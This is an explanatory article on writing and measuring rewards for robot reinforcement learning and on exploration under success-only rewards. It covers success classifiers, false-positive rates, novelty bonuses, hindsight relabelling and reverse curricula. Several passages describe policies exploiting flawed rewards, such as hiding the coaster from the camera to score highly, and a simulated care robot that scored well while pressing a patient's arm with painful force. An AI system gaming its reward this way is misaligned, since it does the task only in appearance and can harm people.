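# Specifying rewards for robot reinforcement learning: why it limits real-world use, and how it interacts with exploration

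## What a reward function does and why robots make it hard to write

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to increase the total reward over time. The rule that produces the reward is the reward function. Roboticists use reinforcement learning for skills that are hard to program by hand, such as walking over rough ground or pushing a plug into a socket. They can use existing learning algorithms, which are fairly general, but they usually need a new reward function for each task. Someone has to write the function, measure the reward or train a second program to produce it. Many researchers think this work, known as reward specification, limits the use of reinforcement learning in homes and streets more than any weakness in the algorithms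 does.

### A robot in a corridor

A wheeled robot starts at one end of a twenty-metre corridor and has to reach the door at the other end. Ten times a second, it reads its sensors and sets its wheel speeds. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, including the robot's position, heading and speed, and the positions of obstacles. A real robot rarely has access to the full state, so it relies on *observations* of it, such as camera images and range readings. Each wheel command is an *action*. The *policy* is the rule that maps observations to actions. It is now nearly always a neural network, and training adjusts that network. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when the robot reaches the door or runs out of time.

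After each step the reward function yields a number r. Training maximises the *return*, which is the sum of these numbers over the episode with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the reward is 1 on arrival at the door and 0 at every other step. A robot that drives straight down the corridor at one metre a second arrives after 200 steps, for a return of 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. A robot that takes 400 steps gets about 0.02. Discounting therefore favours faster arrival, even though the designer put no term for speed in the reward.

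The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from each state if the robot follows that policy. For the straight-driving policy, it rises from 0.13 at the start to almost 1 beside the door, while for a policy that spins on the spot it is zero everywhere. Most algorithms estimate these values from experience and shift the policy towards actions that lead to states of higher value. The reward function defines what counts as higher value, so it has to come from outside the learning process.

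Training can take place on the robot itself or in a simulator, a physics program that runs many copies of the corridor at once. Simulation usually allows far more training steps. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a simulated run in which a language model wrote eight candidate reward functions for an arm that presses a button, and the researchers trained a separate policy on each for a million steps. The five real-robot tasks in *UniIntervene++* (2026) took between 18,000 and 82,000 steps, or 29 to 131 minutes, at about ten steps a second. At that pace, a million steps would take more than a day of continuous motion.

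A real robot also takes up time when it isn't moving. *Mulligan* (2026) reports that sessions on a cable-routing task lasted about three times as long as the recorded movement, which excludes resets, object placement and operator pauses. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) wrote that most experiments at the time involved one robot watched by one person, who reset the scene after each failure and stopped the arm when it did something dangerous. They also traced a steady 5% drop in one grasping policy's performance to wear on the robot's fingers, which had degraded in as few as 800 grasps. Given these problems, it is unsurprising that many of the best results up to 2024, in legged walking, dexterous hands and drone racing, came from policies that engineers trained in simulation and then copied to the robot, as Park, Margolis and Agrawal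 (2024) noted in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*.

### Two jobs for one number

The reward in the corridor defines the task, which is to be at the door and nothing else. It is also the only feedback the learning algorithm gets, so it has to separate better attempts from worse ones while the robot is still bad at the task. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) credits the distinction between defining the task and guiding learning to Jonathan Sorg, and calls the second laying "bread crumbs" for the learner.

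A reward that only defines the task is called a *success-only reward*, or sparse reward. The 1-at-the-door rule is an example. It defines the task well but gives almost no useful feedback at first, because a robot that starts with random wheel commands mostly jitters near its starting point and every episode returns zero. An attempt that covered fifteen metres before the time limit scores the same as one that drove into the nearest wall.

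A *dense reward* gives informative feedback at most steps, before the task is complete. In the corridor, the designer might give the robot one point for every metre it moves closer to the door and subtract one for every metre it retreats. The fifteen-metre attempt now scores higher than the crash, and learning can start from the first minute. But this reward also favours routes that move steadily closer to the door. If a reception desk blocks the corridor and the only way past begins with backing up, the reward leads the robot straight to the desk. The robot may well stay there, since every way round starts with a loss of points.

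*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the same tension in general terms. Rewards that are easy to optimise tend to drift from what the designer meant, while rewards that match the intent, such as a flag for task completion, can be too sparse to learn from. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that such a flag does not show whether a given action moved the task forward, changed nothing or undid earlier work. In an example from *Event2Reward*, by Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), a robot carrying a cup to a shelf lets it slip back onto the table. The remaining work is hard to measure but has clearly increased, and a success-only reward does not reflect that change.

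Nie and colleagues also measured how much intermediate feedback helps. They trained real robot arms with a success-only reward and, in a second set of runs, added a dense term from a network that estimates progress. After 30 minutes of training, average success on three precise insertion tasks was 23.3% without the extra term and 60.0% with it. On three object-handling tasks, the figures were 66.7% and 90.0%. Success was defined the same way throughout, so the gains came from the added feedback. The gain was smaller on the object-handling tasks, where the robot began with a *pretrained policy*, one that had already learned by imitation from many demonstrations. A robot that succeeds fairly often from the start plausibly needs less intermediate feedback, but the tasks and the learning algorithm also differed between the two groups, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

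### Why games and simulators supply a reward and a street does not

A video game comes with a score that can serve as the reward. In a simulator a reward is almost as easy to get, because the position of every object is stored in memory and a line of code can read it to test for success. For the corridor, that line would be "if the distance to the door is under half a metre, return 1". *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) lists several such tests. Grasping a bottle counts as a success once the bottle is at least 0.25 metres up, and screwing in a light bulb counts once the bulb has made more than one full turn. The bottle reward is ten if the test passes and zero if it doesn't, minus small penalties for fast or jerky motion that apply to every task.

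Even in simulation, some rewards are hard to write. The simulator holds the positions of all the particles in a cloth or a liquid, but it is still hard to write a rule for when the cloth is folded or the liquid poured. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of deciding that a robot had finished one step of a task and could go on to the next. One was a rule that reads the simulator's variables. The other was a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on images and text, which uses pictures of the scene. With rigid objects, the rule led to better policies, with 72% average success against 57% for the VLM. The VLM did slightly better with deformable objects, at 31.5% to 27.0%, and clearly better with fluids, at 51.9% to 39.5%. Only six of the 75 tasks involved deformable objects or fluids, so the exact margins deserve little weight, but we would expect such a reversal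 if the difficulty lies in writing the rule.

In simulation, a reward function can read variables such as the distance to a door directly, but a real robot has to estimate them from its sensors. Laboratories usually add equipment to measure them. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists examples from earlier work: thermal cameras to track liquid, motion-capture rigs to track objects, and accelerometers to detect whether a door has opened. Ibarz and colleagues add a cheaper method for grasping, which checks how far the gripper has closed and compares pictures of the bin with and without the grasp. Each of these methods works only for a particular task and setup. Ibarz and colleagues also point out that a main attraction of learning from camera images is that nobody has to build a vision system to locate the objects, but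 computing the reward from those images requires building one.

Even if the robot can tell that it has reached the door, a reward for reaching it leaves out other things the designer wants. The robot should also avoid scraping paint, pinning pedestrians to the wall or arriving at full speed. People rarely state such conditions to one another, but a reward function contains only what someone put into it. Deciding how much each condition should count is no easier than remembering to include it. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier remark that it is hard to put a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

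A reward function can omit serious harms. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated care robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the benchmark's own reward, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

The obvious alternative to writing a reward function is to have a person watch the robot and judge whether it did well. Singh and colleagues observe that this is often easier than writing a program to make the same decision. But a training run on a real robot passes through tens or hundreds of thousands of states, far more than anyone will label, so their method tried to get by with 25 to 75 yes-or-no questions per run.

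People also cannot see everything that matters, so human judgment is a less reliable fallback than it sounds. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the authors watched videos of trained policies and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score on a set of tabletop tasks, but only 0.36 on the care tasks and 0.26 on a set of humanoid tasks. The paper attributes the weaker agreement to quantities that hardly show on video, such as contact force and forward speed. The study had only two raters, and some of the disagreement may be due to the benchmark, since the paper also found that its walking and crawling rewards reward motion that is neither.

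### The bottleneck claim

Singh and colleagues made an early and often repeated version of this complaint. They wrote that having to instrument the scene again for every new task "poses a significant bottleneck to widespread adoption of reinforcement learning for robotics". Seven years later, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) made a broader claim in *RoboReward*, a project that trains and tests VLMs as judges of robot behaviour. They say that algorithms can now train policies efficiently on real robots, but that wide use has been "severely limited by the absence of accurate and informative reward models". A *reward model* is a trained network that assigns rewards from observations such as video. Without one, they say, a project has to either have people label episodes by hand or use hand-crafted reward functions, which are complex, brittle and take long trial and error to develop. Others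 place the bottleneck elsewhere. For Park and colleagues, it is the manual design of the whole training environment, which includes the observations, the actions and the simulated physics as well as the reward.

The 2019 statement is about sensors. The 2026 statement is about making rewards accurate, which also depends on measurement, and informative, which requires rewarding partial progress. Neither covers side effects such as the scraped paint. It helps to split the claim into three problems.

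- **Saying what is wanted.** Someone has to turn "reach the door" and all its silent conditions into one number, with a weight for each. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that most real systems have several costs to keep down at once, and that much of the work of deploying the method goes into formulating the reward.
- **Measuring it.** The robot, or something in the room, has to detect whether the wanted thing happened.
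- **Making it learnable.** The number has to vary in a useful way while the robot is still failing, within whatever number of trials the project can afford.

All three recur with each new task if the work is done by hand. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes this point in its survey of 114 methods meant to replace the task-by-task work with one reusable evaluator. Spending a month on the reward may be worthwhile for a factory machine that does one job, but repeating that work for each of a household robot's thousand chores is impractical.

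A reward can be hard to state, measure, or learn from, and easing one of these difficulties does not necessarily ease the others. A simulator removes most of the difficulty of measuring but leaves the other two. A success-only reward is easy to state but tends to be hard to learn from, while a dense reward is often the reverse. *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) lists reward specification among the persistent bottlenecks of real-world training, and uses a plain success-only reward without any learned or hand-crafted guidance. A human operator makes up some of the difference by taking control of the robot for roughly 15 to 20% of the steps early in training and at most 3% near the end.

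## Deciding what counts as success and detecting it on a real robot

To reward a robot for success, a designer must first turn the instruction into a condition that a program or a person can check. For "put the mug on the shelf", a first attempt might require the mug to be within the shelf's edges, with its lowest point less than a centimetre from the surface. A robot can meet that condition while still holding the mug, so the designer adds that the gripper must be open and the mug must have been still for a second. The condition now covers what the instruction states, but it still accepts a mug lying on its side, a mug with a broken handle, or a mug that has pushed two glasses off the shelf.

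Published success conditions contain many of these extra requirements. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a robot to whip one block out of a Jenga tower, and an attempt counted only if the tower stayed up. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence counted an espresso as made if the robot finished every step within 200 seconds without a serious mistake, such as spilling the coffee. In one of their T-shirt tests, the shirt also had to end up with its collar facing up. They added this requirement to test whether training could remove one fault, folding the shirt with the collar underneath. Some conditions suit the experimenters more than any future user. Luo and colleagues counted a memory card as inserted only if it was fully in its slot and the latches had not locked,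 because an unlocked card was easier to take out for the next attempt.

The designer also has to decide when the condition must hold. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between wanting an event at every step (as in balancing), at one particular step, or at least once. For the mug, "at least once" would count it as a success if the robot set the mug down and then knocked it off, so the condition should apply at the end of the episode.

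### Ways to check the condition

In a simulator, it is easy to check whether the success condition is met, so the remaining errors are in the condition itself, such as a missing test for whether the mug is upright. On a real robot, the check itself can also be wrong.

One option is to add sensors, such as accelerometers or motion capture. The readings are accurate, but the robot can then train only where the equipment is. An accurate measurement can also be a poor measure of success. Singh and colleagues tried to teach a robot to drape a cloth over a box using only the gripper's distance from a target position, measured with the arm's joint sensors. The gripper moved straight to the target without draping the cloth over the box.

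A programmer can instead write a vision program that finds the mug in a camera image and estimates its position. This needs no extra hardware, but the programmer has to redo the work for each new kind of object. The program may also fail when the arm blocks the view or the light changes. Ibarz and colleagues found that the ceiling lights had been switching off for part of the night, and the very dark images compromised their training data. A program that compares pictures taken before and after a grasp would probably have trouble with such dark images.

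A person who labels each episode as a success or failure can apply almost any condition, including unwritten ones, as long as violations are visible. But this requires someone to watch all of training, and observers miss things like excessive force.

The last option is a *success classifier*, a neural network that estimates the probability that a camera image shows a finished task. It needs only example images and the cameras the robot already has. It typically errs by assigning a high probability to an image unlike any in its training data, and this error is much more harmful in reinforcement learning than in other uses.

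### Rewards from a success classifier

Singh and colleagues used neural network classifiers for three tasks on a real arm, including pushing a mug onto a coaster. For that task, the user placed the mug correctly and photographed the result, varying the scene between pictures. These photos were the positive examples, and nobody had to show the robot how to move the mug there. The negative examples were images of the unfinished task. The classifier learned to tell the two sets apart.

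During reinforcement learning, the classifier processes the camera image at each step, and the reward is the logarithm of its output. An output of 0.001 gives a reward of −6.9, an output of 0.1 gives −2.3, and an output of 0.9 gives −0.1. If the output rises gradually as the mug nears the coaster, the robot gets useful feedback before it succeeds. But the output often jumps from almost 0 to almost 1, and the reward is then little better than a success-only reward. To make the output change more smoothly, Singh and colleagues also trained the classifier on blended images, so that a blend of 30% finished scene and 70% unfinished scene gets the label 0.3. In simulation, this greatly improved performance at opening a door and lifting a ball, but slightly reduced it at pushing.

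Training changes the policy to produce whatever images the classifier scores highly. Suppose the negative examples come from a robot making random movements. They mostly show the arm near its starting position, so the classifier was never trained on an image in which, say, the gripper hides the coaster, and its score for that image could be anything. If the score is high, the policy learns to hide the coaster, and the recorded reward rises while the mug stays where it was.

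Fu and colleagues measured the effect in simulation. They trained a fixed classifier on success states and states from a random policy, then used it to reward a four-legged robot for crawling to a point three metres away. On average, the robot still finished 2.71 metres from the goal. On the real arm, policies trained with Singh and colleagues' fixed classifier failed every trial of all three tasks.

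### Retraining the classifier and asking the user

Fu and colleagues' remedy, called VICE after the initials of their title, is to keep training the classifier on the robot's own experience. In outline, it repeats three steps:

1. The robot runs its current policy and stores the images it sees.
2. The classifier trains on equal numbers of the user's success images, labelled 1, and the robot's stored images, labelled 0.
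3. The policy trains on rewards from the updated classifier.

If the classifier scores the gripper-over-coaster image too highly, the policy produces that image often. The image then appears many times among the negatives, and the next round of classifier training lowers its score. The robot's genuine successes are also labelled 0, but training on equal numbers of positives and negatives limits the damage. Even if every stored image showed a perfect success, half of the success images used in training would be labelled 1 and half 0, so the classifier's best output for them would be 0.5, still far above its output for an obvious failure.

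With VICE, the crawling robot finished 0.64 metres from its goal, compared with 1.61 metres when the reward was a true signal of being in the goal region, so the classifier was also providing useful guidance on the way to the goal. But the method needed many examples. Fu and colleagues supplied 500 success states for the crawling task and 10,000 for a task in which an arm pushed an object using camera images. The learning algorithm also discarded old experience, and Singh and colleagues report that it needed millions of steps.

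Singh and colleagues made VICE practical on a real arm with two changes. They switched to an algorithm that reuses old experience, and they added *active queries*, in which the system shows the user an image from training and asks whether the task is complete. Every 250 or 500 steps, it picks the image with the highest classifier output since the last query. Singh and colleagues found that this worked better than picking the image the classifier is least sure about. A policy can exploit only false positives, and those are among the high-scoring images. If the user says yes, the system adds the image to the success examples. Otherwise it does nothing, since VICE already treats the image as a negative.

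Each task started with 80 success images. The table gives the success rate over ten trials of each trained policy.

| Task | Training | Questions | Fixed classifier | Queries only | VICE only | VICE with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 90 minutes | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 4 hours | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book in an empty slot | 3 hours | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

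With only ten trials, a policy with a true success rate of 75% would still get ten out of ten about once in eighteen tests. But the difference between 0% and 100% on all three tasks is much too large to be luck, and neither remedy was reliable alone. The book task also shows an advantage of classifiers over a single target photograph. The shelf had several empty slots, and the robot usually chose the nearest, whereas a photograph would have limited it to one slot.

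### Training without a person present

In *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) used VICE without asking a person questions during training, so that a robot could train alone. Their three-fingered hand learned to turn a valve to a given angle and to slide four beads along a rod until two were at each end. For each task, they spent under an hour collecting 200 images of success, then left the robot to train. A second policy regularly moved the objects into unfamiliar positions, so nobody had to reset the scene.

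The valve policy succeeded from nearly all starting positions after about 5 hours, where success meant ending within 15 degrees of the target. The bead task took about 17 hours. (One caption in the paper swaps these times, but the detailed results support this order.) At around 20 hours, the bead policy succeeded in more than 80% of ten test runs, compared with 10% for random movements. With VICE alone, without a second policy to disturb the objects, the hand failed from most starting positions.

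People measured these success rates in tests after training had ended. The valve and the beads had no sensors, so during training the only measure of progress was the classifier that the policy was learning to satisfy. The learned reward also slowed training. In a simulated version of a harder task, with exact object positions as input and regular resets, the policy needed about 700,000 samples with VICE and about 200,000 with a reward computed from the object's true position. Gupta, Zhu and colleagues wrote in a blog post on the project, *The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning* (2020), that the system was still largely limited to small workspaces and fairly simple tasks.

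### Using the classifier's uncertainty to direct the search

An accurate classifier can still hinder exploration. If it outputs almost 0 for every unfinished state, the robot can't tell which ones are worth exploring. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) addressed this with a classifier whose output stays high where it has little evidence.

To score a state, their method trains the classifier twice, once with that state added to the data as a success and once with it added as a failure. Let p₁ be the probability of success that the first version gives the state, and p₀ the probability of failure that the second version gives it. The reward is

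r = p₁ / (p₁ + p₀).

If the state resembles nothing in the data, the classifier can fit either label easily, so p₁ and p₀ are both high and the reward is near 0.5. If the robot has visited the state many times without success, the classifier can't fit the success label against that evidence, so p₁ and the reward are both low.

When the classifier treats every state separately, the reward for a state that the robot has visited N times and that appears G times among the user's success examples is exactly (G + 1)/(N + G + 2). A state outside the success examples earns 1/2 before the first visit, 1/10 after eight visits and 1/100 after 98. This is an exploration bonus, an extra reward for visiting rarely seen states. A neural network carries over what it learns between similar states, so unvisited states that resemble the success examples score higher than other unvisited states, whereas a bonus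 based only on visit counts would send the robot everywhere equally. In one maze, the policy learned the task after covering only about 70% of the available states.

Training two classifiers for every state would be far too slow, so Li and colleagues first train a network that can adapt to an added example in a single update. Their method learned faster than standard VICE on most of the seven tasks, and it beat methods that reward novelty alone. All seven tasks were simulated, and in most of them the classifier received the full state instead of camera images, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method would work on a real robot.

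### How a small error rate can spoil the reward

A success detector can be right 95% of the time and still give as many false rewards as true ones. Suppose a robot early in training succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and the detector recognises 95% of the successes but wrongly accepts 5% of the failures. In 1,000 attempts there are 50 successes and 950 failures, and the detector rewards 47.5 of each on average.

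The proportion of false rewards depends heavily on how often the robot already succeeds. About 84% of rewards are false at a 1% success rate, compared with 5% at a 50% success rate. The rewards are therefore least reliable at the start of training, when the policy has the fewest true successes to learn from.

Classifier errors usually come from particular kinds of image, and a policy can learn to produce those images. Random errors would mostly just slow learning down. The calculation also assumes one check per attempt, but many systems check every camera frame. If a 5% error applied independently to each of 100 frames, more than 99% of failed attempts would get at least one false reward. Neighbouring frames look alike and tend to share errors, so the real figure should be lower, but a per-frame error rate still understates how often failed attempts earn a reward.

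### What projects used in 2025 and 2026

VICE, active queries and MURAL date from 2018 to 2021. Many recent projects use simpler methods, either a fixed classifier for each task or a person's label for each episode.

Luo and colleagues' 2024 system provided a common method for training the classifier. An operator remotely controls the robot through successful and unsuccessful attempts, collecting about 200 positive and 1,000 negative images in around five minutes. The classifier usually exceeds 95% accuracy on test data, and the operator may add examples of any mistakes. A classifier that always output "failure" would be 83% accurate on data with this mix, so 95% is less impressive than it sounds. Even so, the trained policies succeeded in every test, mostly after one to two and a half hours of training. *HACTS* (2025) applied almost the same method to closing a rubbish bin. *Dexterous Grasping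 with Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also used classifiers, because some kinds of success are hard to define with explicit rules. *PAKT* (2026) used a separate classifier for each of four assembly tasks because success looked so different in each, and it rewarded the robot only when the classifier's output exceeded 0.85. A high threshold reduces false positives but misses more true successes.

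A fixed classifier failed completely in 2019 but works in these projects, likely in part because the operator now collects unsuccessful attempts on purpose, so the negatives include more of the states that a policy might exploit. It likely also helps that Luo and colleagues start with 20 to 30 demonstrations and have a person correct the robot during training. This keeps the policy closer to situations in the classifier's training data and supplies true successes early, when false rewards do the most harm. The newer classifiers also build on networks already trained on large image collections. Luo and colleagues did not test these explanations separately. Adding examples whenever the classifier makes a mistake is close to what active queries did, except that the operator has to notice the mistake.

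Projects with longer tasks often rely on people to label success. For all but one of the tasks in *RL-100* (2025), a supervisor pressed a key when the robot finished. Singh and colleagues had considered it impractical to label every episode, but robots that start from demonstrations need far fewer episodes. The *RL-100* robots ran about 7,000 episodes in 85 hours across all tasks, or one every 44 seconds. Labeling at that rate is tedious but possible. The final policies succeeded in all 1,000 test trials.

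Amin and colleagues also used one success label per episode, and turned it into a reward that favours speed. The robot loses one point per step, a success ends the episode with no further deduction, and a failure brings a large extra penalty. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) describes the same rule for humanoid robots in shops, with a penalty of 80. With that penalty, a failure after 50 steps would score −130 and a success after 150 steps would score −150, so the rule ranks a success above a failure only if the failure ends fewer than 80 steps sooner.

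*DexPIE* (2026), in its overview of related work, describes other projects that write a reward function by hand, use a VLM to judge the video, or label each stage of the task as the robot completes it.

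## Why rewarding only success makes exploration hard

With a success-only reward, a robot can't start learning until it has succeeded once. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) gives an example for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each state. The estimates start at zero and stay there until the robot happens to complete a correct sequence of actions. Until then it is *exploring*, or trying actions whose results it doesn't yet know, with nothing to guide it. Training time therefore depends heavily on how often the robot succeeds by chance.

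### Two corridors

Suppose the robot in the corridor moves one metre at a time, forward or backward with equal probability, and the door is 20 metres from the start. If it backs into the wall at the start, it stays where it is. There is no time limit.

Let Tₖ be the average number of moves it takes to get from position k to position k + 1. At the wall, half of all moves succeed, so T₀ is 2. Further along, half of all moves advance the robot, and the other half drop it back to k − 1, from where it has to return to k and try again:

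Tₖ = 1 + ½(Tₖ₋₁ + Tₖ), which simplifies to Tₖ = Tₖ₋₁ + 2.

On average, the robot needs 2 moves to gain the first metre, 4 to gain the second, and 40 to gain the last. Gaining n metres takes n(n + 1) moves in total, so this 20-metre corridor takes 420 moves, or about seven minutes at one metre a second.

Now change one rule, so that any backward move sends the robot all the way back to the start. Let Eₖ be the average number of moves before it first reaches position k. To reach k + 1, it must reach k and then make one more move, and half the time that move puts it back at the start:

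Eₖ₊₁ = Eₖ + 1 + ½Eₖ₊₁, which simplifies to Eₖ₊₁ = 2Eₖ + 2.

The average number of moves is 2 for 1 metre, 6 for 2 metres, 14 for 3 and 30 for 4, or 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 for n metres. For 20 metres that is 2,097,150 moves, or 24 days of driving. In a 40-metre corridor, the first robot would need 1,640 moves and the second about 2.2 trillion, which would take some 70,000 years.

Textbooks call the second corridor a combination lock. Random exploration finds everything in a reasonable time if each move has an equally likely reverse, a property Liu and Brunskill (2018) identified in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*. The first corridor has this property. In the second, one move can undo 19 others, and no single move restores them.

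Driving across a room is like the first corridor, since a robot that takes a wrong turn loses little more than the time to turn back. How long it holds each random command still matters. If it chose a new direction every ten centimetres, the corridor would be 200 moves long and take 40,200 moves, or 67 minutes, to cross. Inserting a plug at the end of a long sequence is closer to the second corridor. The robot has to grasp the plug, lift it, turn it, line up the prongs and push, and if it drops the plug at any stage it loses most of its progress. The comparison is rough, because a real arm has far more than two choices at each step, which makes chance success rarer, but many slightly different sequences work, which makes it more common.

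Training budgets on real robots are much smaller than the second figure. *SLOPE* (2026) compares methods on a real arm after 15,000 steps, or about an hour of training. In 15,000 moves, a random policy would reach the door about 35 times in the first corridor but would have less than a 1% chance of reaching it at all in the second.

Standard algorithms still fail on some tasks that reward only success. In *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026), two of them never succeeded on the Unlock task, and a third succeeded in 0.02% of attempts. A method that scores how close an attempt comes to satisfying a formal description of the task reached 87.67%. That score is a form of guidance, but several other remedies keep the success-only reward.

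### Rewarding novelty

A small change to the reward can sometimes help. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Exploration with and without a Map*, analysed Q-learning with a reward of −1 for every move until the robot reaches the goal. The task is the same, but every action the robot tries now gets a negative estimate. Untried actions keep their initial estimate of zero, so the robot prefers them. With n states, it reaches the goal in at most the order of n³ moves if actions have predictable results and every state is reachable from every other.

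This depends on a table with a separate entry for each action in each state. A neural network generalises between similar states, so trying one action can also lower the estimates for actions the robot has never tried. That may be why the same −1 reward was not enough in the robot experiments in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), where the standard algorithm solved none of the three tasks.

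An exploration bonus explicitly rewards novelty. A common form adds α/√N to the reward, where N is the number of times the robot has visited the state and α sets the size of the bonus. The bonus for the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus for the first. In the second corridor, a robot that knows the first five moves well earns more by repeating them and trying something new at position 5 than by wandering near the start. An ideal explorer would remember every wrong move and go straight back to the first untried choice. It would guess wrong at about half the positions and reach the door after 125 moves on average, instead of two million. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) derives a similar figure for a related problem, in which the best possible explorer needs (L + 1)/2 attempts for a problem of size L.

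Exploration bonuses help robots less because robots have so many states to visit. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested a count-based bonus on a simulated arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a target out of reach, or pick up a box and hold it at a point in the air. They tried eleven bonus sizes and four grid sizes for counting visits, and the best combination made some progress on sliding and none on the other two tasks. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) points out that even the best general-purpose exploration may have to visit every state at least once. If we divide the range of each joint of a seven-joint arm into ten parts, the arm has ten million configurations, and visiting each once at ten steps a second would take nearly twelve days. Adding a block that can be in any of 900 places on the table would raise that to 28 years.

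Much of what is new to a robot is irrelevant to its task. Camera images almost never repeat, so designers often reward prediction error instead of counting visits. A network predicts the next observation, and the robot gets a larger bonus when the prediction is wrong. A television showing random static then yields a bonus forever, because static is unpredictable. A robot might likewise get endless bonuses from watching a busy street through a window or handling a cloth that crumples differently each time. It can also get a bonus for knocking a glass off the table. Li and colleagues' classifier reduces this problem by favouring new states that resemble the user's examples of success, but the user must provide those examples.

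### Treating a failure as success at another goal

A robot that tries to push a box to a mark and leaves it 12 centimetres to the left has failed. It has also shown how to push a box to a point 12 centimetres left of the mark. *Hindsight experience replay*, the method that Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced, makes use of this second fact. The policy takes the goal as an input along with its observations, and training works as follows:

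1. The robot attempts a goal and stores each step with the reward it earned.
2. The algorithm copies the steps, replaces the goal with a position the box actually reached, and recomputes the reward.
3. The policy trains on both versions.

Nearly every attempt now succeeds at something. As the robot improves, the box ends up in more places, and the policy gradually learns to move it to the positions the designer cares about.

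Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried relabelling on a puzzle in which the program flips one bit at a time to match a target string. The standard algorithm solved strings of up to 13 bits, and with relabelling it solved strings of 50. A novelty bonus wouldn't help much here, because a 50-bit string has about a quadrillion possible states. On the simulated arm, relabelling solved all three tasks almost perfectly. The most effective version paired each step with four positions the object reached later in the same attempt, and it was the only one to master sliding.

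They then copied the pick-and-place policy to a real arm, where it succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it in simulation with one-centimetre errors added to the observations, it succeeded in all five. A full training run took at least 160,000 attempts. On the real arm, that would have taken at least 81 days if each attempt lasted 44 seconds, as episodes did on the *RL-100* robots.

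The method needs a learning algorithm that can learn from actions chosen for a different goal, and a way to tell which goal a given state satisfies. The second requirement is trivial to meet for a box position in a simulator, but not with a success classifier, because a network trained on pictures of a mug on a coaster can't judge whether the mug reached some other place. Some failures are also useless as examples of success. A collapsed Jenga tower satisfies the goal "collapsed tower", but practising that goal is unlikely to teach the robot to remove a block cleanly.

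Relabelling also fails if the robot never moves the object. If a box ends where it began, the substituted goal was already met at the first step, so the robot learns nothing about moving boxes from the attempt. For pick-and-place, Andrychowicz and colleagues initially had to start half the training attempts with the box already in the gripper. They later found this was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) repeated the task without starting any attempts with the box in the gripper, and relabelling alone always failed.

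### Starting near the goal

Even in the second corridor, a robot that starts one metre from the door succeeds half the time. Once it has learned that last move, the designer can start it two metres away, where it again has only one new move to discover. The robot needs about two attempts to succeed at each stage, so it first succeeds from the far end after about 40 attempts instead of a million.

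Starting training near the goal is an old idea. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey, describes an early method called "learning from easy missions", which judged how close the robot was to the goal by how large the goal looked in its camera image. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Florensa, Held and colleagues generate the starting points automatically. Their method starts from a single state in which the task is complete and collects nearby states by making short random movements. The policy trains from those states, and the method keeps the ones from which the policy succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time. More random movements from these states produce the next, slightly harder set.

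They tested it on a simulated seven-joint arm. One task was to lower a ring over a tight-fitting peg, and another was to insert a key, turn it, push it in and turn it back. When training started from positions all over the workspace, the final success rates were about 10% for the ring and 2% for the key. Nearly all of those successes came from starts where the ring was already on the peg or the key was almost in place. With the expanding set of starts, the arm learned to complete both tasks from a wide range of distant positions.

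The method requires the designer to be able to put the robot and its objects into any chosen state. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real robot someone has to balance the ring halfway down the peg. Random movements must also be able to lead away from the goal and back again, which rules out tasks such as cracking an egg. Even when a way back exists, random movements may not find it. *Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control* (2019) therefore takes its starting states from a recorded demonstration, working backwards from the end. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021) warn in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation* that an unrepresentative set of starting states can make the policy too specialised or slow its expansion away from the goal.

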